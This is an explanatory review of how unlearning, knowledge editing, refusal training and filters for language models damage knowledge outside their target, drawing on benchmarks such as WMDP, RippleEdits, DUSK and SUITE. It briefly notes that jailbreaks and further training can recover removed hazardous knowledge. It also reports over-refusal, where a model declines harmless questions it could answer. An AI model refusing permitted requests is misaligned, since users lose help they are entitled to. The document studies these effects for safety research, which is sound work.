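# Measuring collateral damage when a model is made to forget or refuse narrowly

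## Removing one piece of knowledge from a model

A large language model learns by predicting the next word across large amounts of text, and in doing so it stores facts in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Developers sometimes want to remove one body of those facts, change one fact, or make the model decline one kind of request, while leaving everything else as it was. The target is whatever they want removed, changed or refused. Collateral damage is, roughly, the avoidable loss that the intervention causes outside the target.

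Hazardous biology is the standard example. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to make three openly available models forget knowledge that would help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. One of them, Zephyr-7B, is a chat model with about seven billion weights. Its accuracy on four-option questions about hazardous biology fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. In its summary of *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety called general accuracy "nearly untouched" by an earlier version of the method. But one of the 57 subjects is introductory virology, where Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, roughly what guessing would give. Its accuracy in college biology dropped about five points. The larger Yi-34B model also fell sharply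 in virology, from 57.2% to 22.3%, while its overall score dropped two points.

A biology student could still use the altered model for most of the syllabus, but not for the chapter on viruses. A nurse who asked it how hepatitis B differs from hepatitis C would be relying on a model with no measurable knowledge of the subject. Li and colleagues concede that their method removes too much, and suggest that developers keep the original model for approved users such as virology researchers. The nurse and the student would most likely still get the altered model, because they use the ordinary product.

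### Five ways to intervene

Unlearning is further training, or a direct change to the weights, meant to remove specified knowledge from a model. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 180 papers and found that the main motives were privacy, copyright and safety. The ideal result is the model that training would have produced without the unwanted texts. Retraining a large model from scratch costs far too much, and outside auditors rarely have the data, so unlearning methods try to approximate that result more cheaply. The approximation can be shallow. When Li and colleagues retrained an unlearned model on the cybersecurity texts, it regained the lost performance.

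Knowledge editing changes a model's weights, or adds new ones, so that the model gives a new answer about one fact. Its main use is to update a model without retraining it. Unlike unlearning, it specifies what the new answer should be. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a new US president. After the edit, the model should also give the new name when asked about the American head of government, but its answer about the British prime minister should stay the same. Editing researchers call this preservation of unrelated answers locality or specificity.

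Refusal training changes a model's responses without removing the underlying knowledge. Developers train the model on example requests paired with the replies they want, or on human judgments of which reply is better, until it declines requests such as how to make a nerve agent. Li and colleagues describe this as the primary safeguard against misuse, but jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the refusal, can still draw out the knowledge. This was a large part of their case for unlearning. The collateral damage from refusal training also differs from that of unlearning, because the model may be able to answer a harmless question and still decline to.

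Filters on inputs and outputs are separate programs, often small language models. They check the user's request before it reaches the main model, or the answer before it reaches the user, and block whatever looks dangerous. The main model's weights do not change. Companies can use filters when they serve a model from their own machines, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filter out. Qiu and colleagues class some related techniques, which adjust the prompt or the output, as unlearning at inference time. For measuring damage, these techniques are closer to filters, since removing the adjustment restores the original model exactly.

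Developers can filter training data before the model exists, removing texts about the target so that the model never learns the material. Only someone who trains a model from scratch can do this, and correcting a mistake is expensive because it requires more training. Li and colleagues point out that users may also restore the missing knowledge by training the finished model further. Filtering risks collateral damage because the dropped documents also contain other knowledge. For example, a paper on a dangerous virus also contains a good deal about how harmless ones replicate.

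### Methods that recur in the experiments

Training normally adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, a number that is small when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. Gradient ascent instead raises the loss on the texts to be forgotten, and it has no natural stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the updates can stay about as large even after the model has forgotten an example, so the weights keep moving and the model soon produces gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse.

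Gradient difference (GradDiff) minimizes the loss on texts to be kept minus the loss on texts to be forgotten. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that it worked better than plain gradient ascent, although every method they tried made the model less useful.

Zhang and colleagues propose negative preference optimization (NPO) as a fix for the collapse. It multiplies the gradient-ascent update by a factor that shrinks as the model forgets. In the simplest setting the factor is 2r/(1 + r), where r is the altered model's probability for the unwanted answer divided by the original model's. At the start r is 1, so the factor is also 1 and the update has full strength. Once the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, the factor is about 0.18.

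The virology figures above come from RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word. Li and colleagues train the model so that, at one chosen layer, the activations on forget texts grow large and point in a fixed random direction, so later layers cannot use them. A second term in the loss penalizes any change to the activations on harmless texts.

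ROME and MEMIT are methods for editing facts in a model. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) traced the recall of facts to the network's middle layers, at the last word of the subject's name. ROME treats one weight matrix there as a lookup table in which the subject is the key and the recalled fact is the value. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, ROME computes a new value and writes it in with a small correction (a rank-one update) chosen to disturb the other entries as little as possible. MEMIT edits many facts together and spreads the change over several layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, reports sets of edits 100 times larger than other approaches could handle.

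ROME's update formula gives some indication of which other outputs an edit will damage. The edit changes the output for any other subject in proportion to how far that subject's key overlaps with the edited one, after an adjustment for how keys are distributed in a sample of Wikipedia text. Editing a fact about the Space Needle therefore hardly affects unrelated subjects, but has more effect on subjects that the network represents similarly. MEMIT's update, as described in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), relies on the same kind of overall statistics about existing keys, so it also protects old entries on average rather than individually.

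### Forget sets, retain sets and the scores

Tests of unlearning need two sets of texts or questions. The forget set represents the knowledge to be removed, and the retain set represents what the model should keep. Developers use such sets both to train the altered model and to test it, though the training and test sets may contain different material. Most of the sets discussed below come from three benchmarks.

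- TOFU contains 200 invented authors with 20 questions each. Maini and colleagues first teach a model all 200, then ask an unlearning method to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them, and test it on the forgotten authors, the remaining invented ones, real authors and general world facts. Because the authors are fictitious, the experimenters can also train a clean comparison model that never saw the forgotten ones.
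- WMDP contains multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security: 4,157 in the version that gives the figures above, and 3,668 in the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark*. The questions are deliberately one step away from the worst material, so that publishing them does not itself help an attacker.
- RWKU takes 200 famous people as its targets. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, wrote 13,131 questions and fill-in-the-blank items about them, plus 11,379 about neighbours, meaning people and things that are closely related to a target but lie outside it.

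The most common score is multiple-choice accuracy. Li and colleagues take the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D as the model's answer, so a model with no knowledge left still gets about a quarter right. For free-text answers, TOFU and RWKU use ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer appears in the same order in the model's answer.

Perplexity can be measured without test questions. The tester runs the model over a passage, notes the probability it gave to each actual next word, averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and exponentiates the result. If three words had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A jump in perplexity on ordinary prose after an intervention suggests that the model's general command of language has suffered,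 but losing a fact or two would barely change the score.

KL divergence compares the altered model with a reference model, usually the original, by looking at the whole spread of probabilities for the next word. Suppose that after "The capital of France is" the original gives Paris 0.9 and Lyon 0.1, while the altered model gives Paris 0.6 and Lyon 0.4. Both would answer Paris, so accuracy does not move. The KL divergence does:

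0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.365 − 0.139 ≈ 0.23

Two identical models would score zero. The order of comparison matters, since starting from the altered model's probabilities gives 0.31 for the same pair. Maini and colleagues put the original model first and Zhang and colleagues put the altered one first, so KL figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

### The usual test and its gap

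Unlearning is usually considered successful if accuracy is much lower on the forget set but steady on a retain set or a general benchmark such as MMLU. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% tested with a forget set and a retain set. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still follows this approach, using RWKU's questions about the target and its neighbours, then checking general competence on MMLU and two other broad benchmarks.

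The facts most at risk are often in neither the forget set nor the retain set. Thaker and colleagues found that popular benchmarks typically pair forget questions about the target with retain questions that have little to do with it. In training, Li and colleagues had collected a retain set of general biology papers, but RMU worked better when the retain texts were quite unlike the forget texts, because training on similar texts tended to restore the target knowledge. They used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead. As a result, nothing in the training distinguished introductory virology from the dangerous kind, and the MMLU average, spread over 57 subjects, hardly showed the effect. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, they made Zephyr-7B forget international and professional law. Its score on jurisprudence, which they had meant to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%, and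 its overall MMLU score fell by about four points.

RWKU's neighbour questions partly fill the gap, but how well they do so depends largely on how experimenters use them. *RepSelect* (2026) unlearns the first ten people on RWKU's list and uses passages about the next ten as its retain texts. Its 275 neighbour questions are about the same people as the retain texts. A method trained to preserve knowledge about these people has therefore trained on the subjects of the test, and the test would not detect a loss of knowledge about any of the other 180 people on the list.

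## Which losses count as damage

Only accidental losses of knowledge or helpfulness outside the forget set count as collateral damage. Some other changes follow logically from the intervention, and without them the model's answers would contradict each other. Others are intended, because the forget set is only a sample of what the developer wants removed. Test scores alone cannot separate the three, since in each case an answer that used to match the answer key no longer does.

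### Changes that an edit requires

Family relations show most clearly why editing one fact must change some other answers. If a developer adds the fact that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also start to name Jack as a sibling of Lily-Rose Depp, Johnny's daughter. A model that names Johnny as Jack's father but changes nothing else has failed, although a test that rewards unchanged answers would give it a perfect score. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call such consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*.

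Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains six kinds of test question. One of their examples gives the musician Prince a false brother, Nicholas Carminowe. Four kinds of question cover answers that should now change:

- Carminowe's siblings should include Prince, because the relation runs both ways.
- The professions of Prince's siblings should include Carminowe's.
- The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should include Carminowe.
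- Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name, should have the same new brother.

The other two kinds cover answers that should stay the same. Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister, and he still has the same mother. To generate the questions, Cohen and colleagues took facts from the database Wikidata and wrote rules by hand for 54 relations, listing which other relations depend on each. For example, a change of mother can change a person's siblings, aunts and uncles.

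The scores cover only edits that had taken effect and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model, accuracy was 26.5% on the logical consequences of an edit and 37.6% on unrelated facts about the same subject, such as Prince's mother. So the edited model missed about three quarters of the changes it should have made and lost more than 60% of the facts it should have kept. MEMIT did only slightly better on both. *ChainEdit* (2025) treats logical consequences as the hardest category, which fits these results for ROME and MEMIT. But MEND, an editor that trains a second network to shape the weight changes, did worse on questions that combine the edit with another fact than on logical consequences.

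Cohen and colleagues also sorted 200 of ROME's failures on GPT-2 by hand. The model gave the old answer in 27% of them. In the rest it produced something like "unknown", a wrong name or unrelated text, so most failures were new errors rather than old answers left in place. The best overall scores came from a method that leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that".

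RippleEdits works because family trees and locations obey rules that a person can write down. It does not test distant facts, such as whether an edit to the capital of France changes the model's answer about the population of Poland. Cohen and colleagues explain that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect. Nobody has such a list of rules for a target as broad as hazardous biology, so the tester needs another standard of comparison.

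### Three possible references

The simplest standard is the original model's performance. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025) define the change on a topic as the original model's score minus the altered model's score. Anyone with both sets of weights can compute it, and it matches what users notice when a company replaces one model with the other. But it counts every loss alike, including those the removal required. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that removing one concept may mean removing simpler ones that harmless ideas also depend on. They therefore do not prescribe an ideal pattern of loss, beyond the broad agreement that losses should be large near the target and small far from it.

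Comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set deals with this problem directly. If the retrained model also lacks a fact, its absence from the unlearned model is not damage. Thaker and colleagues call this comparison the gold standard, and *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) builds its theory of collateral forgetting on it. But retraining is expensive, and the forget set can be hard to define. A developer can delete a newspaper's articles before retraining, but knowledge useful for a biological attack is scattered in small amounts across thousands of ordinary papers, and each choice of papers to drop yields a different retrained model. Thaker and colleagues observe that in some benchmarks, only the test questions define what the model is supposed to forget.

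Retraining can also be the wrong standard for safety. If a dangerous protocol appears in both a deleted paper and a retained one, a model retrained without the deleted paper may still learn it. Comparison with that model would then count knowing the protocol as correct, which is reasonable when the deletion answers a copyright claim but not when it is meant to remove knowledge of a weapon.

The remaining option is a written specification of what the model may lose and what it must keep. It can cover a concept as easily as a list of documents, and it can take the purpose of the removal into account. Li and colleagues sketch one for WMDP with three levels of hazard. The model should keep general biology but lose expert virology and techniques such as reverse genetics, which reconstructs viruses. It should then be unable to produce recipes for weapons, because they depend on the expert knowledge.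 However, whoever writes the specification may draw the lines to suit the removal method. A short specification also leaves gaps. In this one, an undergraduate virology course falls somewhere between general biology and expert virology.

### Virology after unlearning

That gap matters for Zephyr-7B, which lost 26.5 points in virology to RMU but only one point on MMLU as a whole.

Losing introductory virology is arguably a success, because the subject is part of the target. Li and colleagues designed WMDP to reduce hazards by removing their precursors, neighbours and components, and its biology questions concentrate on viruses that could cause a pandemic. A person who does not understand how viruses replicate will struggle to modify one. Rinberg and colleagues note that models can rebuild a removed capability from harmless fragments, so a model that keeps all the basics may also be able to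 work out some of what it lost. On this view, approved researchers can use the original model.

There is a case for counting the loss in virology as damage, because Li and colleagues chose that subject, along with college biology, to check that nearby general knowledge had survived. Thaker and colleagues also list virology as part of WMDP's retain set. Li and colleagues focused their questions on offensive knowledge because removing defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, could hurt legitimate users. Accuracy in computer security also fell sharply, and they concede that unlearning in that field may harm defenders as much as attackers.

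The loss is better interpreted as damage than as success. Losing the parts of virology an attacker would need can count as success, but the score fell to the level of guessing, so the model also lost parts with no plausible use in a weapon, such as how two kinds of hepatitis differ. Some of the 26.5-point drop may have been unavoidable, but the published scores do not show how much.

Comparison with a retrained model would not settle whether a fall in introductory virology scores is damage, because the result depends on what the developer deletes. If the developer deletes only the research papers behind the WMDP questions, the retrained model will still learn introductory virology from textbooks, so the fall counts as damage. If the developer deletes every text about viruses, the retrained model will also score near chance, so the same fall does not count as damage.

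Even an unavoidable loss may be too large to accept. Li and colleagues wrote WMDP questions about chemistry but did not try to make models unlearn the subject, because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the harm to the models' general abilities.

### Facts that the forget and retain documents share

When the target is a document, comparison with a model retrained without it shows which losses count as damage, even for facts that also appear elsewhere. Suppose a newspaper demands the removal of an article reporting a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Tokyo, and an encyclopedia entry in the retain set mentions a strong tremor there. A model retrained without the article would still learn about the earthquake, but not the newspaper's wording or, if no other text gives it, the magnitude. *DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to introduce a benchmark for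 this kind of overlap.

One dataset covers 120 invented professors, with 20 questions and answers about each written by GPT-4. It presents this material in five documents of different styles: a chronology, a feature story, an interview, a news report and a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and the other 60 appear in only one each, 12 per document. One document, chosen at random, becomes the forget set. An ideal method would remove that document's 12 unique professors and its particular wording, but keep the 60 shared professors and the 48 who appear only in the other documents.

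Jeung and colleagues trained one copy of the language model LLaMA-3-8B on all five documents as the original, and a second copy on only the four retained documents as the reference. This kind of retraining takes little compute because both copies start from the same finished model and the professors appear nowhere else in its training data.

The benchmark has seven metrics. One measures how closely the model reproduces the forgotten document's wording. Three use ROUGE-L to score answers about professors who appear only in the forgotten document, in all documents, or only in the retained ones. The fifth averages scores on six general benchmarks. The sixth, privacy leakage, measures how well an observer could use the model's word probabilities to tell forgotten text from unseen text, compared with the retrained model. The seventh, retain deviation, measures the same for retained text.

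The test covered nine methods. Six are gradient ascent and NPO, each used alone or with one of two terms that protect the retained documents: ordinary training on them, or a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. The seventh is RMU. The eighth, task vectors, trains a copy of the model on the document to be forgotten and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original weights. The ninth, task arithmetic for unlearning (TAU), first applies gradient ascent to the passages the model has memorized best, then subtracts a task vector.

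| Model | Facts only in the forgotten document (lower is better) | Shared facts | Facts only in retained documents | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 24.9 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 38.6 |
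| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| NPO + retain training | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 37.8 |
| NPO + KL | 30.4 | 52.7 | 52.8 | 37.7 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Task vectors | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 35.8 |

The retrained model has almost none of the unique facts and nearly all of the shared ones, which shows that the two can be separated. No unlearning method came close to this. RMU kept the most shared knowledge, with a score of 74.0, but also kept more than half of what it should have forgotten. Gradient ascent forgot the most but lost about half of the shared facts. Most methods did suppress the forgotten document's wording, so a test of copying alone would have overstated how well they worked.

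Part of the loss comes from the experiment's design. Jeung and colleagues stopped each method after the first pass through the data at which its score on retained-only facts fell below 70, so every method had to show some loss on those facts. Some methods fell much further below 70 than others, which makes their ranking unreliable. The stopping rule does not explain why, relative to the retrained model, eight of the nine methods lost a larger proportion of the shared facts than of the retained-only facts, while RMU lost about a quarter of each.

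The probability-based metrics can miss this damage. RMU's retain deviation was 0.1%, well inside the range that Jeung and colleagues label as preserved, although its score on shared facts was 24 points below the retrained model's. When Jeung and colleagues raised the weight on retained documents from 0.5 to 2 in gradient ascent with retain training, more shared knowledge survived. Raising it to 5 brought little further gain, and heavy weighting left more of the target in the model.

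### Harmful and legitimate uses of the same concept

In DUSK, a model should either forget or keep each fact. That is too coarse for much safety work, because the same knowledge of computer intrusion helps both attackers and companies that hire people to test their defences. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) tests whether unlearning can remove the harmful uses of a concept and leave the legitimate ones.

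Kale and Harris's benchmark has 2,583 pairs of texts covering 68 concepts, most commonly cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation. The harmful half of each pair is an unsafe GPT-3.5 response from an existing dataset. For the harmless half, GPT-5 wrote a harmless request about the same concept and an answer of similar length. Kale and Harris trained models on both halves, applied four unlearning methods to the harmful half, and had GPT-5.4 score the responses to harmful and harmless requests. Contextual separation is the helpfulness score on harmless requests minus the harmfulness score on harmful ones.

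They also trained two models for comparison. One saw only the harmless texts. The other saw the harmless texts plus the harmful requests paired with short refusals. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Trained on harmless texts only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
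| Harmless texts plus refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO, a simpler form of NPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| UNDIAL, which lowers the probability of harmful words | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

RMU did best of the four unlearning methods but reached only half the separation of the model trained on harmless texts. All four could train on harmless texts about the concepts they were altering, whereas RMU in the virology case had only general Wikipedia text. Closely matched retain data was evidently not enough to achieve the same separation.

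The table also shows that the result depends on which model RMU is compared with. RMU's helpfulness of 0.52 is 0.07 below that of the model it started from and 0.15 below that of the model trained only on harmless texts. Compared with the model before any of this training, RMU appears to have gained 0.26. The model trained only on harmless texts is the right reference for damage, because it shows what the model would have been like had it never seen the harmful texts.

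Separation should not be used to measure damage, because it also rises with safety. The model trained with refusals has higher separation than RMU but a lower helpfulness score. Its helpfulness is also 0.19 below that of the model trained on the same harmless texts without refusals, which Kale and Harris consider consistent with some over-refusal. The concepts with the worst separation also varied by model. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on Qwen-2.5-3B, a smaller model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama.

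These scores may overstate how well models distinguish one use from another. Different models wrote the harmful and harmless texts, so a method could pick up on style instead of purpose, and Kale and Harris derived the test questions from the training texts. They also left out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, so their results apply more to fraud and disinformation than to the virology case.

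### Whether RWKU's neighbours can be kept

For RWKU, whose targets are real people, the boundary between intended forgetting and damage is open to objection. Thaker and colleagues argue that when retain questions correlate with the material to be unlearned, effective unlearning should lower the retain score. RWKU's neighbours are closely related to its targets by design. Suppose the target is an actor and a neighbour question asks whom a director married. If the answer is the actor, the question tests a fact about the target, and a model that has truly forgotten the actor should get it wrong. Jin and colleagues provide neither forget texts nor retain texts with RWKU, so a tester cannot simply retrain a model without the target to see which neighbour questions it still answers correctly.

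One can reply that the benchmark sets the boundary by rule. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) places the neighbour questions outside what the model should forget. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) treats them as facts the model must preserve, and compares their role to that of TOFU's retain set. The comparison is imperfect because TOFU uses invented authors with no real-world ties to one another, while famous people's lives overlap.

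Such a rule settles how to score an answer, but it does not show that any model could satisfy both demands. To show that, it would be enough to find one altered model that failed nearly every question about the targets and still answered the neighbour questions as well as the original. *RepSelect* avoids the problem by taking its neighbour questions from other people on the list, so it does not test the facts closest to each target. A tester who wants to include those facts can first read the neighbour questions and set aside any that restate a fact about the target.

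## What makes something a neighbour

A question can be close to the target in several respects, and an intervention may damage one kind of neighbour while sparing the others. Suppose the target is the Challenger disaster, in which a US space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. At least six kinds of question lie near it:

| Kind of neighbour | Example |
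|---|---|
| Same entity, another fact | In what year did the shuttle Challenger first fly? |
| Related entity | Under which president was William Rogers secretary of state? (Rogers later led the investigation of the disaster.) |
| Same category | In what year did the airship Hindenburg burn? |
| Same topic, further away | In what year did NASA launch the Hubble Space Telescope? |
| Same sentence form | How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100 metres? |
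| Same word, another meaning | How deep is Challenger Deep, the lowest point of the ocean floor? |

These kinds of neighbour overlap. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 shares both a category and a topic with the Challenger disaster, and any question about Challenger's first flight also contains the word "Challenger". The CounterFact benchmark for model editing uses another kind of neighbour: other subjects for which the answer from before the edit is true.

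Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, built a benchmark called SUITE that covers most of these kinds. Its four targets are the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness, and the conservatorship that gave other people legal control over Britney Spears's affairs. SUITE's main gap is related entities. The topics it places around the Challenger disaster leave out the crew members, the company that made the boosters and the commission that investigated.

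### How SUITE builds its questions

For each target, the language model Gemini 3 Pro extracted 25 facts, each containing a single detail, and Peleg and colleagues checked them with ChatGPT and by hand. Each fact has three questions. A direct question names the shuttle Challenger and asks for the detail, such as how many seconds after liftoff it broke apart. A reverse question gives the detail and asks which shuttle it describes. An indirect question, such as "How many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur?", doesn't name the shuttle, so the model has to identify it first. Models train on the direct and reverse questions, and the indirect ones appear only in the test.

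Each question also has ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the versions for training and Gemini 3 Pro wrote those for testing, so that a method could not do well just by adapting to one model's style. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of the versions elicits it, while the retain score is an average over all retain questions.

Most of the retain questions fall into 16 tiers, numbered 0 to 15 from closest to most distant. Tier 0 covers the shuttle Challenger apart from the disaster, tier 1 the Columbia disaster, tier 2 the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1, and tier 15 the International Space Station. Tiers 0 to 10 have 50 questions each, half for training and half for testing. Tiers 11 to 15 have 25 each, all used to test whether training on the nearer topics also protects topics the model did not train on.

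Gemini judged the order of the tiers, and people corrected it. Chernobyl is in tier 3, ahead of the test flights of another shuttle, Enterprise, in tier 6. The collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge is in tier 10, ahead of Apollo 11 in tier 14. Being a disaster, or happening in 1986, evidently counted as much as involving space flight. The tiers also differ in difficulty. The original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct model correctly answered 33.2% of the questions in tiers 1 to 10 and 64.8% in tiers 11 to 15, so only the change from the original score is informative.

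The remaining retain questions fall into three sets. Questions in the first have the same sentence form as the forget questions but are about unrelated subjects, such as Usain Bolt. The second, the lexical set, uses words from the forget questions in other contexts. The third covers general knowledge, such as the year Julius Caesar was assassinated.

### What an earlier kind of test missed

LKF, an earlier benchmark, covers lesser-known historical facts. To compare LKF's design with SUITE's on equal terms, Peleg and colleagues rebuilt it from SUITE's material and called the result LKF\*. The forget questions in LKF\* are all direct. Its retain set is the 125 training questions from tiers 1 to 5, and its retention test uses reworded versions of them.

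Peleg and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on LKF\* with six methods and scored the resulting models on both benchmarks. GradDiff, NPO and RMU appeared in earlier sections. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimization problem. JensUn trains the model to answer forget questions with a fixed refusal and to match the original model's probabilities on retain questions. JensUn++ is their refinement of JensUn. The table gives the percentage of retain questions answered correctly.

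| Model | LKF\* retain test | General knowledge | Same form | Lexical | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–5, new questions | Tiers 6–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.7 | 86 | 36 | 70 | 44 | 36.0 | 47.6 |
| GradDiff | 44.9 | 64 | 6 | 42 | 0 | 13.6 | 18.8 |
| NPO | 76.5 | 85 | 26 | 58 | 16 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| PDU | 46.4 | 87 | 20 | 64 | 12 | 24.0 | 34.0 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 84 | 34 | 56 | 0 | 37.6 | 44.8 |
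| JensUn | 26.9 | 88 | 24 | 64 | 0 | 36.0 | 43.2 |
| JensUn++ | 24.1 | 87 | 36 | 70 | 0 | 32.0 | 43.2 |

The LKF\* test rewords the retain questions. GradDiff and NPO both train the model on the correct answers to those questions, so the test mostly measures how well the model learned them. GradDiff raised the model's LKF\* score from 27.7% to 44.9%, and NPO nearly tripled the original score. On new questions from the same five tiers, the model's score fell from 36.0% to 13.6% with GradDiff and to 20.8% with NPO.

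Only GradDiff seriously harmed general knowledge. The other five methods stayed within two points of the original model, so a tester who looked only at general knowledge would have passed them all. Yet every method lost at least 28 points on tier 0, and four scored zero. Tier 0 has only 25 test questions, so each is worth four points, but the original model answered 11 correctly, and a fall from 11 to none is hard to attribute to chance. The loss barely shows in SUITE's overall retain score, which averages over hundreds of questions. JensUn++ scored zero on tier 0, while its overall score fell only from 51.1% to 47.1%.

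RMU's scores on the other tiers look good partly because it removed so little. When Peleg and colleagues added reverse and indirect questions, they could still recover all 25 facts about the disaster from the RMU model, 96% from the NPO model and 92% from the PDU model. The figures were 16% for GradDiff, 12% for JensUn and 4% for JensUn++.

### Training on closer neighbours

Peleg and colleagues then trained the same methods on SUITE's training questions, which add tier 0, tiers 6 to 10, same-form questions, lexical questions and general knowledge to the retain set.

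| Model | Overall retain score, trained on LKF\* | Overall retain score, trained on SUITE | Facts still recoverable, trained on LKF\* | Facts still recoverable, trained on SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.1 | 51.1 | 100 | 100 |
| GradDiff | 23.8 | 45.2 | 16 | 4 |
| NPO | 40.8 | 39.8 | 96 | 12 |
| PDU | 39.5 | 46.8 | 92 | 36 |
| RMU | 46.9 | 49.8 | 100 | 100 |
| JensUn | 45.7 | 49.1 | 12 | 0 |
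| JensUn++ | 47.1 | 50.5 | 4 | 0 |

GradDiff gained most, recovering more than three quarters of what it had lost. The amount of data is unlikely to explain this, since the retain set grew only from 375 examples to 450. Peleg and colleagues write that retention improved for every method except RMU, but in their figures NPO's score fell by a point. NPO also forgot far more of the target than before, so even an unchanged score would be an improvement. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the retain data, because SUITE's training set also adds reverse questions to the forget data, which probably account for much of the drop in recoverable facts.

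With JensUn++, the model trained on SUITE answered 36% of tier 0, compared with 44% for the original model and none for the model trained on LKF\*, so most of the loss from LKF\* was avoidable. Some loss remains in harder settings. Removing all four of SUITE's targets one after another with JensUn++ lowered tier 0 scores by between 2.7 and 9.4 points, depending on the model. Removing all four at once from Ministral-3-3B, which is similar in size to the Llama model, lowered its score by 16 points.

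Peleg and colleagues also left out one part of the training set at a time. Leaving out the same-form questions lowered JensUn++'s overall retain score from 50.5% to 48.5%, more than leaving out lexical questions (to 49.5%) or general knowledge (to 50.0%). These are small differences between single runs. Most of the two-point drop came from tiers 1 to 10, while the score on same-form questions fell only from 32% to 30%.

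### Whether sentence form matters most

The strongest claim that sentence form makes a question a neighbour comes from Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* They used 150 questions about ten famous people to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget them, then measured the damage to three sets of neighbours. The first set had 182 questions about people closely tied to the targets, such as Emma Watson, who is tied to J. K. Rowling. The second had 150 questions about other people in the same professions as the targets, such as Mark Twain. The third had 212 questions with the same form as the forget questions but about unrelated entities, such as a question asking when Nelson Mandela was born.

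To define form, Chang and Lee had GPT-4o replace names, dates and titles with a placeholder. They then counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one question into the other, and computed

similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer question)

Questions count as having the same form if their similarity is at least 0.75, and different forms if it is 0.4 or below. The first two sets contain only questions that differ in form from the forget questions. The measure compares spelling more than grammar. "When was X born?" and "Where was X born?" ask for different facts but score 0.88, because they differ by only two edits in 17 characters. "On what date was X born?" asks for the same fact as the first question but scores only about 0.54 against it.

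Chang and Lee kept only questions that the model answered correctly before unlearning, and adjusted the methods so that each made the model forget the targets to a similar degree. Their score averages four measures: word overlap with the right answer, the probability of the right answer, similarity in meaning to the original model's reply, and whether the reply follows logically from the right answer. The four methods were gradient ascent, NPO, and two that teach the model to say it does not know, either by training on such replies directly or by training the model to prefer them to the true answer (direct preference optimization, or DPO). The table shows what share of the original score each set lost.

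| Method | Related people | Same profession | Same form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| Training on "I don't know" | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| DPO | 76% | 70% | 82% |

Under every method, scores fell most on same-form questions, but the extra loss was modest compared with the loss on other questions. A 42% drop on questions about related people is serious damage, whether or not the model still knows Mandela's birthday.

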